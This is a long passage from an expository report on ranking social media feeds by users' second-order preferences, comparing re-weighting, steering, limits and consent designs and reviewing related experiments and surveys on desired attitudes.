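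If she wants the liking itself to fade, the formula hides outrage without checking whether it has that effect. Her liking might fade for lack of exposure, or she might miss the clips and watch them on another app. The ranker will have little evidence either way, because it seldom shows her one. Its estimate of her engagement may therefore stay near 0.9, in which case the clips will return to the top if she sets L to zero. To find out whether her liking has faded, the platform would have to occasionally show her a clip as a test, or ask her.

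### Choosing posts for their effect

A steering ranker scores posts by what they would do to Marta's tastes. It needs an estimate of her present taste, the taste she wishes for, and a model of how content changes tastes. The simplest such model moves her taste a tenth of the way towards the feed's mix at each session:

New taste = old taste + 0.1 × (mix − old taste)

Suppose her taste for outrage starts at 0.8 and she would like it to be 0.3. The platform gives her a feed with a mix of 0.2. Her taste is 0.74 after one session, about 0.69 after two, and 0.30 after 17. A feed with no outrage would get her there in 10 sessions. With a mix of 0.3, her taste would keep getting closer to 0.3 but never reach it.

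The calculation also shows when to stop. Once Marta's taste reaches 0.3, the ranker has to raise the mix to 0.3 to keep it there, or her taste will keep falling towards 0.2. Re-weighting has no such stopping point, because the penalty on clips stays the same however little she likes them.

For several years, computer scientists have been building recommenders that steer people's tastes, under the names "influential" and "proactive" recommendation. Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022) say in *Influential Recommender System* that theirs was the first. Their program takes a person's viewing history and an "objective item", and produces a sequence of recommendations, called an influence path, that leads from one to the other. In their example, Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the objective item is *The Notebook*, a romance. The program recommends *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*,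 then *Titanic*, a romance by the director of *Avatar*, and finally *The Notebook*. It finds these links in other people's viewing records. It also learns an "impressionability" factor for each user, so that it can push harder with people who are more open to influence.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, give a clearer formula:

Score = probability that the user will interact with the item × guiding value

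The guiding value is how much closer the item would bring the user's taste to the target. Tastes and items are points in an abstract space, and users tend to like the items near them. After each interaction, the user's point moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the item, one fifth in the simulations. The Marta example above used the same rule, but with a different fraction and with whole sessions instead of single items.

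Suppose the target is a taste for city reports, and three posts are available. An outrage clip has a 0.9 chance of being watched and a guiding value of −0.1, because it would take Marta further from that taste. A long report has a 0.2 chance and a guiding value of 0.6. A two-minute video about why the tap water on her street has turned brown has a 0.5 chance and a guiding value of 0.3. Multiplying the two numbers gives scores of −0.09, 0.12 and 0.15, so the ranker shows her the video. Including the probability keeps the ranker from offering her worthy reports that she would scroll past.

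### Whose target?

In this research, someone other than the user almost always chooses the target. Zhu and colleagues describe a business that wants customers to notice promotional items or new arrivals. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, start from a "platform-specified target item", such as jazz for a streaming service that has just bought an exclusive jazz catalogue. They reward their program for raising the user's estimated interest in the target, raising the target's rank, and keeping the user clicking along the way. Their paper acknowledges at the end that such strategies should fit users' interests and ethical standards, but no part of the reward measures either.

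Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* that most earlier work does not clearly specify how the targets are chosen. Their own method guides users towards less popular items so that the people who make or sell those items get a fairer share of attention. This goal is more public-spirited than selling jazz, but it still isn't the user's own. Zhu and colleagues and Bi and colleagues drew targets at random for their experiments.

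The mathematics doesn't require this. Any point in the space can serve as the target, and Xia and colleagues already use "virtual" items as targets, which need not correspond to anything in the catalogue. A platform could start from Marta's present position, lower the part for outrage, raise the part for city reports, and use the result as the target. Translating her wish into such a change is the hard part, because programs learn these spaces from behaviour and the dimensions seldom have names. An engineer would need attribute scores again to find out which direction leads away from outrage.

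Some of the methods also rely on hiding the target from the user. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) has a language model plan the path and sets a minimum length to keep it from recommending the target directly. A method in *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) shows the target to a user's contacts who already have the corresponding interest, so that they influence the user. Marta could hardly notice this, let alone agree to it. If the target is her own, though, the platform has no reason to hide it. It can recommend a city report on the first evening and tell her why it is there.

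### How steering can go wrong

The evidence that steering works comes from simulated users. Zhu and colleagues report that 25.9% of their film paths and 14.2% of their music paths reached the objective within 20 recommendations, meaning that the program's list came to include the objective, assuming the user accepts everything on the list. Bi and colleagues drop that assumption. Their simulated users became more interested in the targets, but accepted only 40% of the recommendations, against 56% with an ordinary recommender. These users' tastes also changed by the same kind of rule that the method assumes, so the test shows that the method works if people's tastes change that way, but not whether they do.

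Small changes to the rule matter a lot. If Marta's taste moves a twentieth of the way at each session instead of a tenth, she needs 35 sessions to reach 0.3. What her taste moves towards matters more. The example assumed it was the mix she is shown, but Bi and colleagues count only the items a user responds to positively. Suppose a fifth of her feed is outrage clips, and she watches 90% of those but only 40% of the other posts. Then 36% of what she watches is outrage, so her taste will move towards 0.36 and stop short of her goal, unless she begins to skip more of the clips.

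People may also tire of things. The simulator of Bi and colleagues includes boredom by cutting a user's liking for a category by a fifth when five or more of her last ten clicks belong to it. If people work this way, a ranker could also reduce Marta's taste for outrage by flooding her feed with it until she was sick of it. An instruction only to get her taste to 0.3 doesn't favor either method. Marta very likely prefers one, so a steering system needs her preference-change preferences as a separate input, given as a list of methods it may use.

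Hou and colleagues trained their program by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and each added recommendation tended to increase its reward a little. Within a few hundred training steps, it was giving every user nearly the same path, at the maximum length of ten items. They fixed this by subtracting the average reward per step, so that longer paths earned no more on average. A platform that rewarded its system for each session of "progress" could easily reproduce the original fault, and might end up giving everyone with a wish the same endless programme of self-improvement.

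### Setting a limit

In a more modest design, the ranker still maximises enjoyment but excludes any slate (a set of posts shown together) that it predicts would move the user's tastes against her wish. Carroll and colleagues built most of the components this needs for their penalty on preference shifts, and the user's wish could replace their baselines.

The design depends on prediction, as the model of Carroll and colleagues illustrates. The model has no direct data on tastes, so it estimates a user's present tastes from the posts she has seen and the choices she made. It then predicts her next choice from that estimate, using an assumed rule for how a person with given tastes chooses. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices resemble the real ones. To predict what would happen under a new ranker, the model simulates the ranker's next slate of posts and the user's choice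 from it, adds both to her history, and repeats.

Each of these steps can introduce errors. If Marta watches clips because they start playing by themselves, a rule that treats watching as choosing will overstate how much she likes them. A new ranker will also produce histories unlike any in the records. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different past rankers will include enough similar histories. They also concede that any list of acceptable shifts will be incomplete, so the system will penalise some harmless rankers.

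With Marta's numbers, a simple limit does little. Her taste for outrage is 0.8, and by the rule above any slate with a mix of up to 0.8 leaves it where it is or lowers it, so the limit allows all of these slates. Since she enjoys the clips most, a ranker that maximises enjoyment will go right up to the limit and fill four fifths of her feed with them. Her taste will stay at 0.8 indefinitely, even though she complained about it.

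The platform could instead allow only slates that lower her taste by at least 0.01 a session. The first mix could then be at most 0.7, and her taste would reach 0.3 after 50 sessions instead of 17, with many more clips shown on the way. This steers her slowly and keeps as much of her enjoyment as that pace permits. Some people would prefer it to the quick version.

A plain limit works better for people who fear developing a taste than for people who want to lose one. The user who asks for more political news but dreads becoming an angry person has no target to reach. If her taste for outrage is 0.2, the ranker could show her any amount of news as long as it doesn't raise that figure. The limit gives the platform less power than steering does, since the platform can only reject certain slates, not pursue a goal. The limit also applies to the feed as a whole, so a single furious clip can still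 appear among calmer posts.

Because predictions are noisy, engineers will want to allow a small rise, say 0.002 per session. Over 50 sessions that would permit a rise of 0.1 without any single slate breaking the rule, so the limit should apply to the total change since the user stated her wish. But that total also includes changes with other causes. If an election makes her angrier, the ranker may start blocking news that has nothing to do with it.

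### Asking before a shift

In the last design, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change consent, the system asks before it shows something likely to change a user's tastes. This requires the same kind of prediction as a limit. The ranker shows the item only if Marta says yes. She can decide each case as it comes up, so nobody needs to work out her wishes in advance.

Their comparison with film ratings makes this look easier than it is because, as they acknowledge, ratings don't describe a film's effect on the viewer. A ranker can use an attribute score to warn that a clip shows people screaming at a waiter, but it needs a good model of taste change to warn that the clip will make Marta angrier by next spring.

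Each post also has only a small effect. In the steering example, the first session lowers her taste by 0.06. If it contains 50 posts, each accounts for about 0.001. No single post would be worth a question, and 50 questions a night would drive her away. It makes more sense to ask for consent to a whole series of posts: "If your feed stays like this for the next month, you will probably like these clips more than you do now. Is that all right?" She could answer that in a few seconds. She might also want to know how the platform can tell, and at present it couldn't explain much.

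Ashton and Franklin also suggest that the system show users the preferences it has inferred, with past examples as evidence. If it has inferred from someone's behaviour that he likes 1970s musicals, he can confirm or disown that preference. If he disowns it, the system can treat the behaviour as an anomaly instead of a drastic change in his tastes. They regard this as a way to elicit second-order preferences.

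A ranker can act on such a wish only if the platform asks about it precisely. The man may disown the musicals because his mother was using his account, in which case the inference that he likes them was false. Or he may love them and be embarrassed, in which case the inference is true and he dislikes that. The system should ignore the viewing data in the first case but not in the second, where it would discard an accurate estimate and predict his choices worse. If the platform asked Marta whether she likes outrage clips, she would honestly say yes, and it would take this as permission to send more. It needs to ask at least whether the inference is true and whether she wants it to stay true. If she doesn't, it should also ask whether she would like help changing it and what kind she would accept.

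Researchers have studied when conversational recommenders, which suggest things during a chat, should interrupt people with questions. *When and How to Ask* (2026) lists several methods in use, including asking about attributes, trying out a recommendation to see the reaction, and explaining a suggestion to check that it matches what the person wants. It criticises existing systems for relying on fixed stages or a single kind of question, and collects data on which approach people prefer at which point in a conversation. People may have less patience with questions about what they want to want, which are more personal than these questions about what they want to watch or buy.

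Asking Marta also doesn't put posts in order, so the platform still needs one of the other designs to act on her answer.

### What each design needs, and how it fails

| Design | Needs, besides engagement predictions | Likely error | When Marta would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting | Attribute scores for each post, a wish for each attribute, a value for L | A mislabelled post | The same evening |
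| Steering | Attribute scores, her present and wished-for tastes, a model of taste change, a list of acceptable methods | The wrong speed or direction of change | After weeks, if at all |
| Limit | An estimate of enjoyment, a model of taste change, the direction of her wish | A harmful slate passes, or a harmless one doesn't | Rarely, since she never sees what the ranker left out |
| Asking | Her answers and, for consent, a model of taste change | A misread answer, or too many questions | At once |

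All four methods need to know what Marta wishes, and how many such wishes a system could collect is uncertain. They differ in what happens when the recorded wish is wrong, perhaps because she misunderstood a slider or asked out of shame. With re-weighting, she can delete the request and the clips return the same day. Steering takes longer to undo. If she regrets the change once her taste has fallen to 0.3, a feed with a mix of 0.8 needs another 16 sessions to bring her back to 0.7. By then she may no longer want to go back, since a ranker can also alter the wish itself. For the man from a family that despises homosexuality, re-weighting would hide certain videos, while steering would keep changing his taste until he stopped wanting them. A platform should require much firmer evidence of a wish before it steers than before it re-weights.

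Three of the designs also depend at least partly on a model of taste change, and nobody has a reliable one. The tenth per session in Marta's example is a guess. Platforms can't read the true figure from their records, because people who saw fewer outrage clips were often people who liked them less to begin with. The cleanest way to measure it would be to take users who say they want to lose a taste, randomly assign them to feeds with more or less of the content they want to stop liking, and ask them every few weeks how much they still like it and whether they still want to lose the taste. Until someone has done this, re-weighting combined with an occasional question is the most defensible place to start, since it doesn't depend on predicting how Marta will change.

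## Has anything like this been tried, and did it work?

Nobody seems to have ranked people's feeds by the tastes they want to have and then checked whether their tastes changed, but several experiments have come close. Some researchers have ranked articles or posts by what people said they would ideally read, by their values, or by their own descriptions of a good feed. Others have helped listeners explore a kind of music they wanted to know better. The results are mildly encouraging, but none of these researchers asked people directly about their second-order preferences.

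### Articles people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) came closest to trying this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. Their premise is that people often hold one preference but would like to hold another, and that wish is a second-order preference in the strict sense. Their example is someone who is drawn to sensational political opinion pieces but would ideally want to read even-handed reporting.

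To find such gaps, they showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each post, people said how likely they were to read the article now and to save it for later. They also answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" The researchers then trained models to predict both answers for ten of the articles, using only a person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

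Brown argues that a recommender built to respect what people reflectively want could hardly avoid asking them about it, but nobody can answer questions about every post. The method in this study eases that problem by questioning 898 people and using models to predict everyone else's ideals. The predictions were rough, missing by about 25 points on average. The article the models ranked first was among the person's own top three out of ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

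In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts, and each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. One group received the article the models predicted they would actually want most, another the article they were predicted to ideally want most, and a third a random article. Participants could choose the recommended article or a random draw from the ten, but the researchers then had everyone read the recommended article, so that the later ratings would not come only from people who had found it appealing. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random one on every measure. For many people the actual and ideal picks were the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom they differed. Except in the first and last rows, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

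| | Actual pick | Ideal pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it over a random article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People took up recommendations based on their ideal preferences less often than those based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them less, but thought they did them more good. This supports the welfare argument only if feeling better off is a better guide to welfare than enjoyment is. The result is also less surprising than it looks. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a salacious paternity scandal.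 Someone who says she would ideally read about personal finance has already judged that such reading is good for her, and she may be repeating that judgement when she later reports that it made her better off. The experiment did not check whether anyone went on to save more money.

The training data also raise doubt about how much personalisation mattered. If the researchers had recommended everyone the single article with the highest average ideal rating, it would have scored 65 out of 100 on the ideal scale, against 68 for the personalised pick. Personalisation gained more on the actual scale, where it scored 59 against 52. Either people's ideals about reading are more alike than their tastes, or the models were worse at finding differences in ideals. An editor who put the same article at the top of everyone's feed might have achieved most of the effect, but the experiment had no group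 to test this. This matters because much of the case for serving Marta's wish is that it is hers and not an editor's.

The researchers picked the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between the two ratings. Even so, the models would have recommended the same article on both criteria to about half of the 898 people in the training sample. The two rankings would presumably agree more often on an ordinary feed, where posts aren't selected for such gaps.

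The word "ideally" is ambiguous too. If Marta rated an outrage clip 10 out of 100 on the ideal scale, she might mean that she wishes she weren't drawn to it, or only that it isn't worth her time. Only the first is a second-order preference, but the models learn from the same number either way.

One result bears on whether tastes can change. Khambatta and colleagues predicted that people who received their actual pick would say they were more likely to read similar articles in future, and this was the only one of their 11 predictions that failed. Among participants who had wanted to read their recommended article, there was no difference between those given an actual pick and those given an ideal one. Among those who had not wanted to, the ones who had to read an ideal pick were more inclined to read similar articles than the ones who had to read an actual pick, by 0.27 points on the seven-point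 scale. The researchers had not predicted this, the test for a difference between willing and unwilling readers was exactly at the usual threshold of significance, and participants only stated their intentions, minutes after reading. But the result fits the idea that people can come to like what they wish they liked if something gets them past their first reluctance, and a longer experiment could test that.

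### Feeds ranked by values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their value-based ranker for X in two experiments. In the first, 141 X users filled in a 57-item questionnaire measuring how much weight they gave to each of the 19 Schwartz values. A browser extension collected about 270 posts at a time from each person's own "For You" feed. Participants then saw two feeds of 20 posts side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by one of their four most important values, and were asked which contained more content reflecting that value. They chose correctly in 76% of trials, against 50% for guessing. They did best on values that are easy to picture, such as caring (about 90%), and worse on abstract ones, such as the freedom to determine one's own actions (62%). For one value, avoiding upsetting other people, they did no better than chance.

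In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could move only one slider, others up to five, and others all 19. They then tried to pick which of two feeds followed their settings. Those who moved one slider were right 73% of the time, and those who moved more than one were right 62%.

This shows that the ranking makes a difference people can see, though they see it less clearly when they ask for several things at once. The researchers did not ask which feed people preferred or follow anyone over time. They found almost no correlation between the order of the re-ranked feeds and X's order (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1), and conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. A randomly ordered feed would also show almost no correlation with X's, so the figure alone isn't enough to support that conclusion. The make-up of the feeds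 is better evidence. In X's order, pleasure and novelty were the most prominent of the 19 values, while participants who could move all the sliders mostly promoted posts about caring for others and tolerance over posts about status and wealth.

The sliders also show how much people's values differ from what they want in their feeds. Among the 47 people who could move all 19, the average correlation between a value's importance in their lives and the weight they gave it in their feed was 0.39. Someone can care about tradition without wanting to read about it. Neither the importance nor the weight measures what a person would like to enjoy. The sliders might even work against Marta's wish, because many outrage clips are about injustice and raising the slider for equality could bring her more of them.

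Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, considers unreliable. In interviews, they blamed this on algorithms that put engagement first. The researchers then asked them to act as designers and arrange a news feed by hand for an invented person. Participants considered this feed more satisfying and of higher quality than one arranged to maximise engagement.

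The researchers reasonably used an invented person so that participants would not simply try to look good, but this meant nobody had to describe her own tastes, which are what matter for second-order preferences. They also left out four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, because they wanted to understand the gap, not measure how common it is. Participants were also judging their own work, which people tend to like. The most useful finding is that participants put trustworthiness and variety first in the ideal feed but balanced them against posts the invented reader would find engaging and relevant, rather than filling it with worthy news. A ranker that gave moderate weight to people's wishes would do much the same.

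### Feeds built from a description

Users can also describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, suspected that people are bad at this because they leave out requirements that seem obvious, and notice only when the wrong posts appear. They had a language model interview each user about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then the qualities its posts should have, such as tone or length. After each answer, the user marked the preference as mild, normal or essential. One participant wrote that they wanted to learn about current events "in my community". The interviewer asked where that was, and the final instructions called for news of northeast Ohio.

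All 400 participants first wrote a plain description of a feed they would like. Half then went through the interview. The other half wrote a second description by themselves, with a reminder to consider the feed's purpose, the topics, the feelings they wanted from it and anything they wanted to avoid. The system built two feeds for each person from the same 20,000 Bluesky posts. Each person rated the top 20 posts in both feeds and said which feed was better.

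| | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed came from the interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Second feed came from a guided description | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped, but just encouraging people to think harder did not. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds from their first descriptions, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. Some of those who preferred their first feed complained that the interview had made the second too narrow. One called it "extremely repetitive". Another had asked for *Star Wars* and got more of it from the short description, because the extra requirements had diluted the main one.

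Both feeds in this comparison came from the user's own words, so the experiment shows that a better description makes a better feed, but not whether people would prefer either one to their platform's existing feed. The experiment also could not handle images, videos (such as Marta's clips) or posts by people the user knows, which make up most of what many people look at.

People who had gone through the interview rated the feed from their first description lower than people in the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that having to spell out what they wanted made them more exacting. Tests of feeds built on second-order preferences will have the same problem, probably in a worse form. If a platform asks Marta whether she is happy with her tastes, she may judge every feed more severely afterwards, and an improved feed could score lower than the old one did before she was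 asked. The researchers dealt with this by having each person rate both feeds after the interview, and these tests would need to do the same.

There is less evidence from longer use. El Malki and colleagues had 15 Bluesky users build feeds with *BONSAI* and interviewed them in two phases over several weeks. Participants found new things to read, kept out irrelevant and hostile posts, and could separate what they meant to see from what caught their eye. The feeds took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others found a strain. Their comments suggested combining a feed they had designed with one that learns from behaviour. By contrast, participants in the study by Popowski and colleagues reported very little frustration (3.4 on a scale of 0 to 20), but they did the task only once, for pay, in about 40 minutes.

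*Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) lets a user adjust her Bluesky feed with a map instead of words. It groups the posts she has liked into clusters that correspond to occasions, such as reading for work or browsing for fun, and she moves a cursor between clusters to change the mix. Five researchers in human-computer interaction tried it for 15 minutes each, which is too few people and too short a time to show that it works. One described how a passing interest, indulged once during idle browsing, kept coming back in unrelated sessions. This participant wanted to keep the interest, but keep it out of unrelated sessions. Marta may feel the same about her clips. But because the map is drawn from past likes, it leaves out any taste a user would like to acquire.

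### Learning to like a new kind of music

Music is the best place to look for evidence that recommendations can build a taste people wish they had, because people often want to get into a genre and listening data show roughly whether they did. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, followed Spotify users for six weeks. In the first session, participants chose one of 13 genres to explore, with instructions to pick one "that you are curious about and that you would like to know better". Of the feed and playlist experiments described here, this one comes closest to asking people what taste they would like to have, though a person can be curious about jazz without caring whether she ends up loving it.

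Each participant then received a playlist from that genre to listen to over the following week. Some, chosen at random, got mostly songs typical of the genre, while the rest got mostly songs from the genre that resembled what they already played. In three later sessions, they used a slider to adjust this mix for the next playlist. At least 338 people completed the first two sessions and 251 completed all four.

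People who had begun with a playlist of typical songs set the slider further from their existing tastes in the second session, but this effect faded in later ones. After trying various positions, most people settled near the middle. The share who played the playlist at least twice fell from 86% for the first to 55% for the third, though people found the later playlists more helpful for exploring the genre.

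People who had picked a genre far from their usual music were more satisfied with typical songs from that genre than with songs chosen to resemble their old favourites. This raises a doubt about the influence-path methods described earlier. Their small, familiar steps may suit a target the user has not chosen, but someone who has decided to learn about classical music may prefer typical classical pieces to those that sound most like her dance playlist. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences (2025)* favours gradual change for listeners who want to expand their tastes, so it is still unclear how quickly recommendations should move away from what a listener already likes.

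Liang and Willemsen compared the tracks participants played most on Spotify at the start and end of the study, and found that they had moved "somewhat closer" to the chosen genre. This is the right kind of measurement because it looks at what people played, not what they said. There are reasons for caution, though. The researchers had asked people to play the playlists, which could push those songs up the list of most-played tracks even if the listener didn't care for them. Every participant received playlists, so there was no comparison group of equally curious people whose tastes might have drifted the same way without them. The researchers also did not invite back several people who had spent very little time with the tool, so those who stayed were probably keener. Finally, the last measurement came at the end of the six weeks, while participants were still using the tool, so it is unknown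 whether the shift lasted.

The order of the genre list may also have affected which genres participants chose. The researchers put the genres furthest from each person's current taste at the top, because in an earlier single-session study this order had led people to choose more distant genres. Participants typically chose from the upper half of the list, so some of the apparent wish to know classical music better may be a tendency to pick from near the top.

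In another music study, *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), 110 people who did not particularly know or like electronic music received it every day for 12 weeks and became more open to it. One participant, who had not asked to like electronic music, later thanked the researchers and reported discovering artists "that I really liked". A ranker that offered people only what they had already said they wanted to like would miss such cases, just as it would have missed Ellie House. The study also cites Liang and Willemsen as showing that nudges can favour exploration in both the short and the long term. That overstates the effect of the starting playlist, at least, which faded within weeks.

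These experiments were all about gaining a taste. None tried to help people lose or weaken one, as Marta wants to do, and that may work quite differently. A listener who plays a new genre every day has many chances to find something she likes in it, while a feed without outrage clips gives Marta no chance to discover that she dislikes them. It is also unclear how much ordinary feeds strengthen her taste for the clips. According to *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, recent studies of whether recommenders reinforce existing preferences give "mixed and inconclusive" results. If ordinary feeds do little to strengthen her taste, a different feed may do little to weaken it.

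Changing what a feed contains can at least change attitudes. El Malki and colleagues describe an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which lowering the rank of anti-democratic posts reduced animosity between supporters of different parties without making the experience of the feed worse. The researchers chose the direction of that change, and many users would no doubt endorse it, but others might be content with their animosity. Attitudes towards opponents also differ from tastes, since a person may come to think better of the other party and still enjoy embarrassing clips of its politicians.

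### What the studies would learn about Marta

The difference between these experiments and a test of second-order preferences is easiest to see in what each would record about Marta.

| Study | What participants had to provide | What it might record for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues | How much they would ideally want to read each article | A low score for clips and a high one for city reports |
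| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | The importance of 19 values, in life or in their feed | High weights for caring and equality |
| Kim and colleagues | A good news feed for an invented person | Nothing about herself |
| Popowski and colleagues | The purpose, topics and qualities of a feed | "Local news, calm tone, nobody shouting" |
| El Malki and colleagues | Written instructions for a feed | "More about the city, no outrage" |
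| Choi and Lee | Posts they had liked, sorted by occasion | Outrage clips, as one of her tastes |
| Liang and Willemsen | A genre they would like to know better | City reports, as something to explore |

Most of these answers would give Marta a better feed than her clicks do. But each answer would be the same for a neighbour who has never enjoyed outrage clips and has no views about her own tastes. The exception is Choi and Lee's map, where the neighbour would have no outrage clips.

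A direct question would be about the liking itself: "A year from now, would you like to enjoy clips like this more than you do today, less, or about the same?" A new training study could easily add this question to the design of Khambatta and colleagues, with participants answering it for each article alongside the question about how much they would ideally want to read it. If the two sets of answers nearly always agreed, the ideal ratings would be a good stand-in for second-order preferences, and the results in the first table would be evidence for ranking by those preferences. If the answers often differed, the results would be evidence only that people think better of a recommender that respects their considered opinion of what is worth reading.

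### What the platforms allow

Most large platforms let users control their feeds by removing things. Popowski and colleagues observe that people can block accounts or filter keywords, and that platforms take down or hide what breaks their rules. Users who want less of something these tools don't cover have to improvise. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention people who click "like" on other posts, hoping to see less of the unwanted kind, with no way to know whether it works.

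Bluesky goes much further by letting users subscribe to feeds that other people have designed. Outside tools such as SkyFeed and Graze let them build their own from topics, keywords, authors and emotional signals, and tens of thousands of these feeds exist. Users express their preferences this way as rules about posts. El Malki and colleagues point out that a user has to translate a goal like seeing more thoughtful posts about climate policy into lists and filters, then keep adjusting them as her interests change. Giving a language model written instructions removes much of that work, but the same researchers wrote in 2026 that major platforms were only beginning to experiment with such models in their core products. Some platforms also ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time and train models to predict everyone else's answers. All of these methods collect opinions about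 posts, so none would let Marta add that she would like to stop enjoying outrage clips.

It is harder to say whether the controls have much effect. The available figures come largely from the companies and concern a simpler choice, between a ranked feed and a chronological one. El Malki and colleagues report that a group of Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day in 2021. In Meta's 2020 experiments with partly chronological feeds, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These figures show how much activity a platform could lose by giving up engagement ranking, which might make it slow to offer strong controls. They don't measure whether users minded seeing fewer posts. Research from outside the companies is not very encouraging about controls either. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which people had trouble using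 such features and did not understand how their actions changed their feeds.

The experiments on X and Bluesky posts tested tools that researchers had built, so they provide little evidence about how a platform's own settings behave. An outsider could test those settings with the method of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. Volunteers would install an extension that records their feed for a week. Half of them would then ask the platform for less of something, and the extension would keep recording everyone's feed for another few weeks. The other half would serve as a comparison, because feeds also change with the news and the season. If the requested change appeared and then faded, as the effect of the starting playlist did, the platform would have treated the request as one more signal to weigh against months of clicks.

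## How many people hold such wishes, and do the wishes last?

All four ranking designs need a wish as input, and nobody has counted how many people, like Marta, would prefer different tastes in what they watch and read. Psychologists have asked similar questions about exercise, politics, shops and personality, and often about half of the people they ask would like to feel differently. But most of them want only a small change, many of the wishes are too vague to use for ranking posts, and there is hardly any evidence on whether people still hold them a few months later.

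### What people say when asked

The nearest measurements come from social psychologists who study "desired attitudes", meaning how favourably or unfavourably people would like to feel about something, whatever they feel now. Someone who likes Scotch but wishes he liked it less, perhaps because of the expense or the hangovers, has a second-order preference in the strict sense. Wheeler and DeMarree (2019) give this example in *Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies*.

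DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014), in *Wanting other attitudes*, asked 105 students at Ohio State University about ten topics. For each one, the students marked three points on a scale from −4 (negative) to +4 (positive): the attitude they actually had, the one they would ideally like to have, and the one they felt they ought to have. The instructions explained that for some people these would all be the same. The table compares the students' ideal attitudes with their actual ones on five of the topics and across all ten. (The shares are calculated from the published percentages.)

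| Topic | Would like to feel more positive | Would like to feel more negative | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 64% | 2% | 34% |
| The war in Iraq | 40% | 12% | 48% |
| Exercise | 34% | 2% | 64% |
| Abortion | 16% | 23% | 61% |
| Wal-Mart | 15% | 38% | 47% |
| All ten topics | 34% | 13% | 53% |

Across all topics, 47% of the answers showed a gap, but only 13% showed a wish to feel more negative, which is what Marta wants. That share varied widely by topic. Hardly any students wanted to like exercise less, but 38% wanted to like Wal-Mart less. Wal-Mart is probably the closest thing on the list to outrage clips, since many students presumably shopped there and some had misgivings about it. The gaps were also modest, averaging about two points on a scale eight points long.

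Wheeler and DeMarree have asked people about many other topics. The share who want a different attitude ranges from 16% for nudity to 77% for exams (among college students), with a median of nearly 50%. Nobody knows where outrage clips would fall in that range. The way the question is asked also matters. When DeMarree and colleagues asked 133 Stanford students directly whether they wanted a different attitude to exercise, and added that "even small differences are important", 50% said yes, compared with 36% at Ohio State. Those who said yes wanted an average change of about 2.7 on a scale from 1 (slightly) to 9 (extremely). A platform that asked this way would collect many wishes too weak to act on.

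Neither version let people answer that they had never thought about what attitude they would like to have. A student who marked the same point for her actual and ideal attitudes may have been glad of the attitude she had, or she may have had no view of it, like Frankfurt's wanton. The 53% of answers without a gap therefore combine both groups in unknown proportions. A platform deciding whether to weaken a taste should leave it alone in both cases. But a feed that wore down someone's taste for long reports would violate her wishes only if she was glad of that taste.

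The wishes seem to affect what people do, at least slightly. In one experiment that Wheeler and DeMarree describe, participants chose how much sweetener and creamer to have in a cup of coffee before tasting it. Those who liked coffee asked for less. Those who wanted to like coffee more than they did asked for more sweetener and creamer, especially if they said they were committed to the attitude they wanted. These committed participants also drank somewhat more coffee, but this result was only marginally significant. It would be worth asking Marta how committed she is as well as what she wishes. In her feed, the two-minute video about the brown tap water on her street might serve the same purpose as the sweetener.

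These findings apply only loosely to feeds. The two exercise surveys used students, and several of the ten topics were political opinions rather than tastes. People also form an attitude to Wal-Mart as a single thing, whereas someone with a taste for outrage clips may never have named it.

### Wishes too general to rank by

Psychologists have also studied people who want to change their personalities. Reynolds (2020) reports a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the "Big Five" traits, which are extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness to experience. The figure is high partly because it includes anyone who wanted more of even one trait. If wishes about the five traits were independent, a 26% chance of wanting more of each would produce it. Similarly, a person with hundreds of tastes very likely has a wish about one or two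 of them, but designing a ranker requires knowing how many people have a wish about each particular taste.

Adults past student age have such wishes too. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner (2023) note that earlier work relied on students. They studied 2,792 German-speaking adults with a median age of 46 and 6,787 English-speaking adults with a median age of 32. Most participants in both groups were women. People typically want to change the traits that they and others think they lack.

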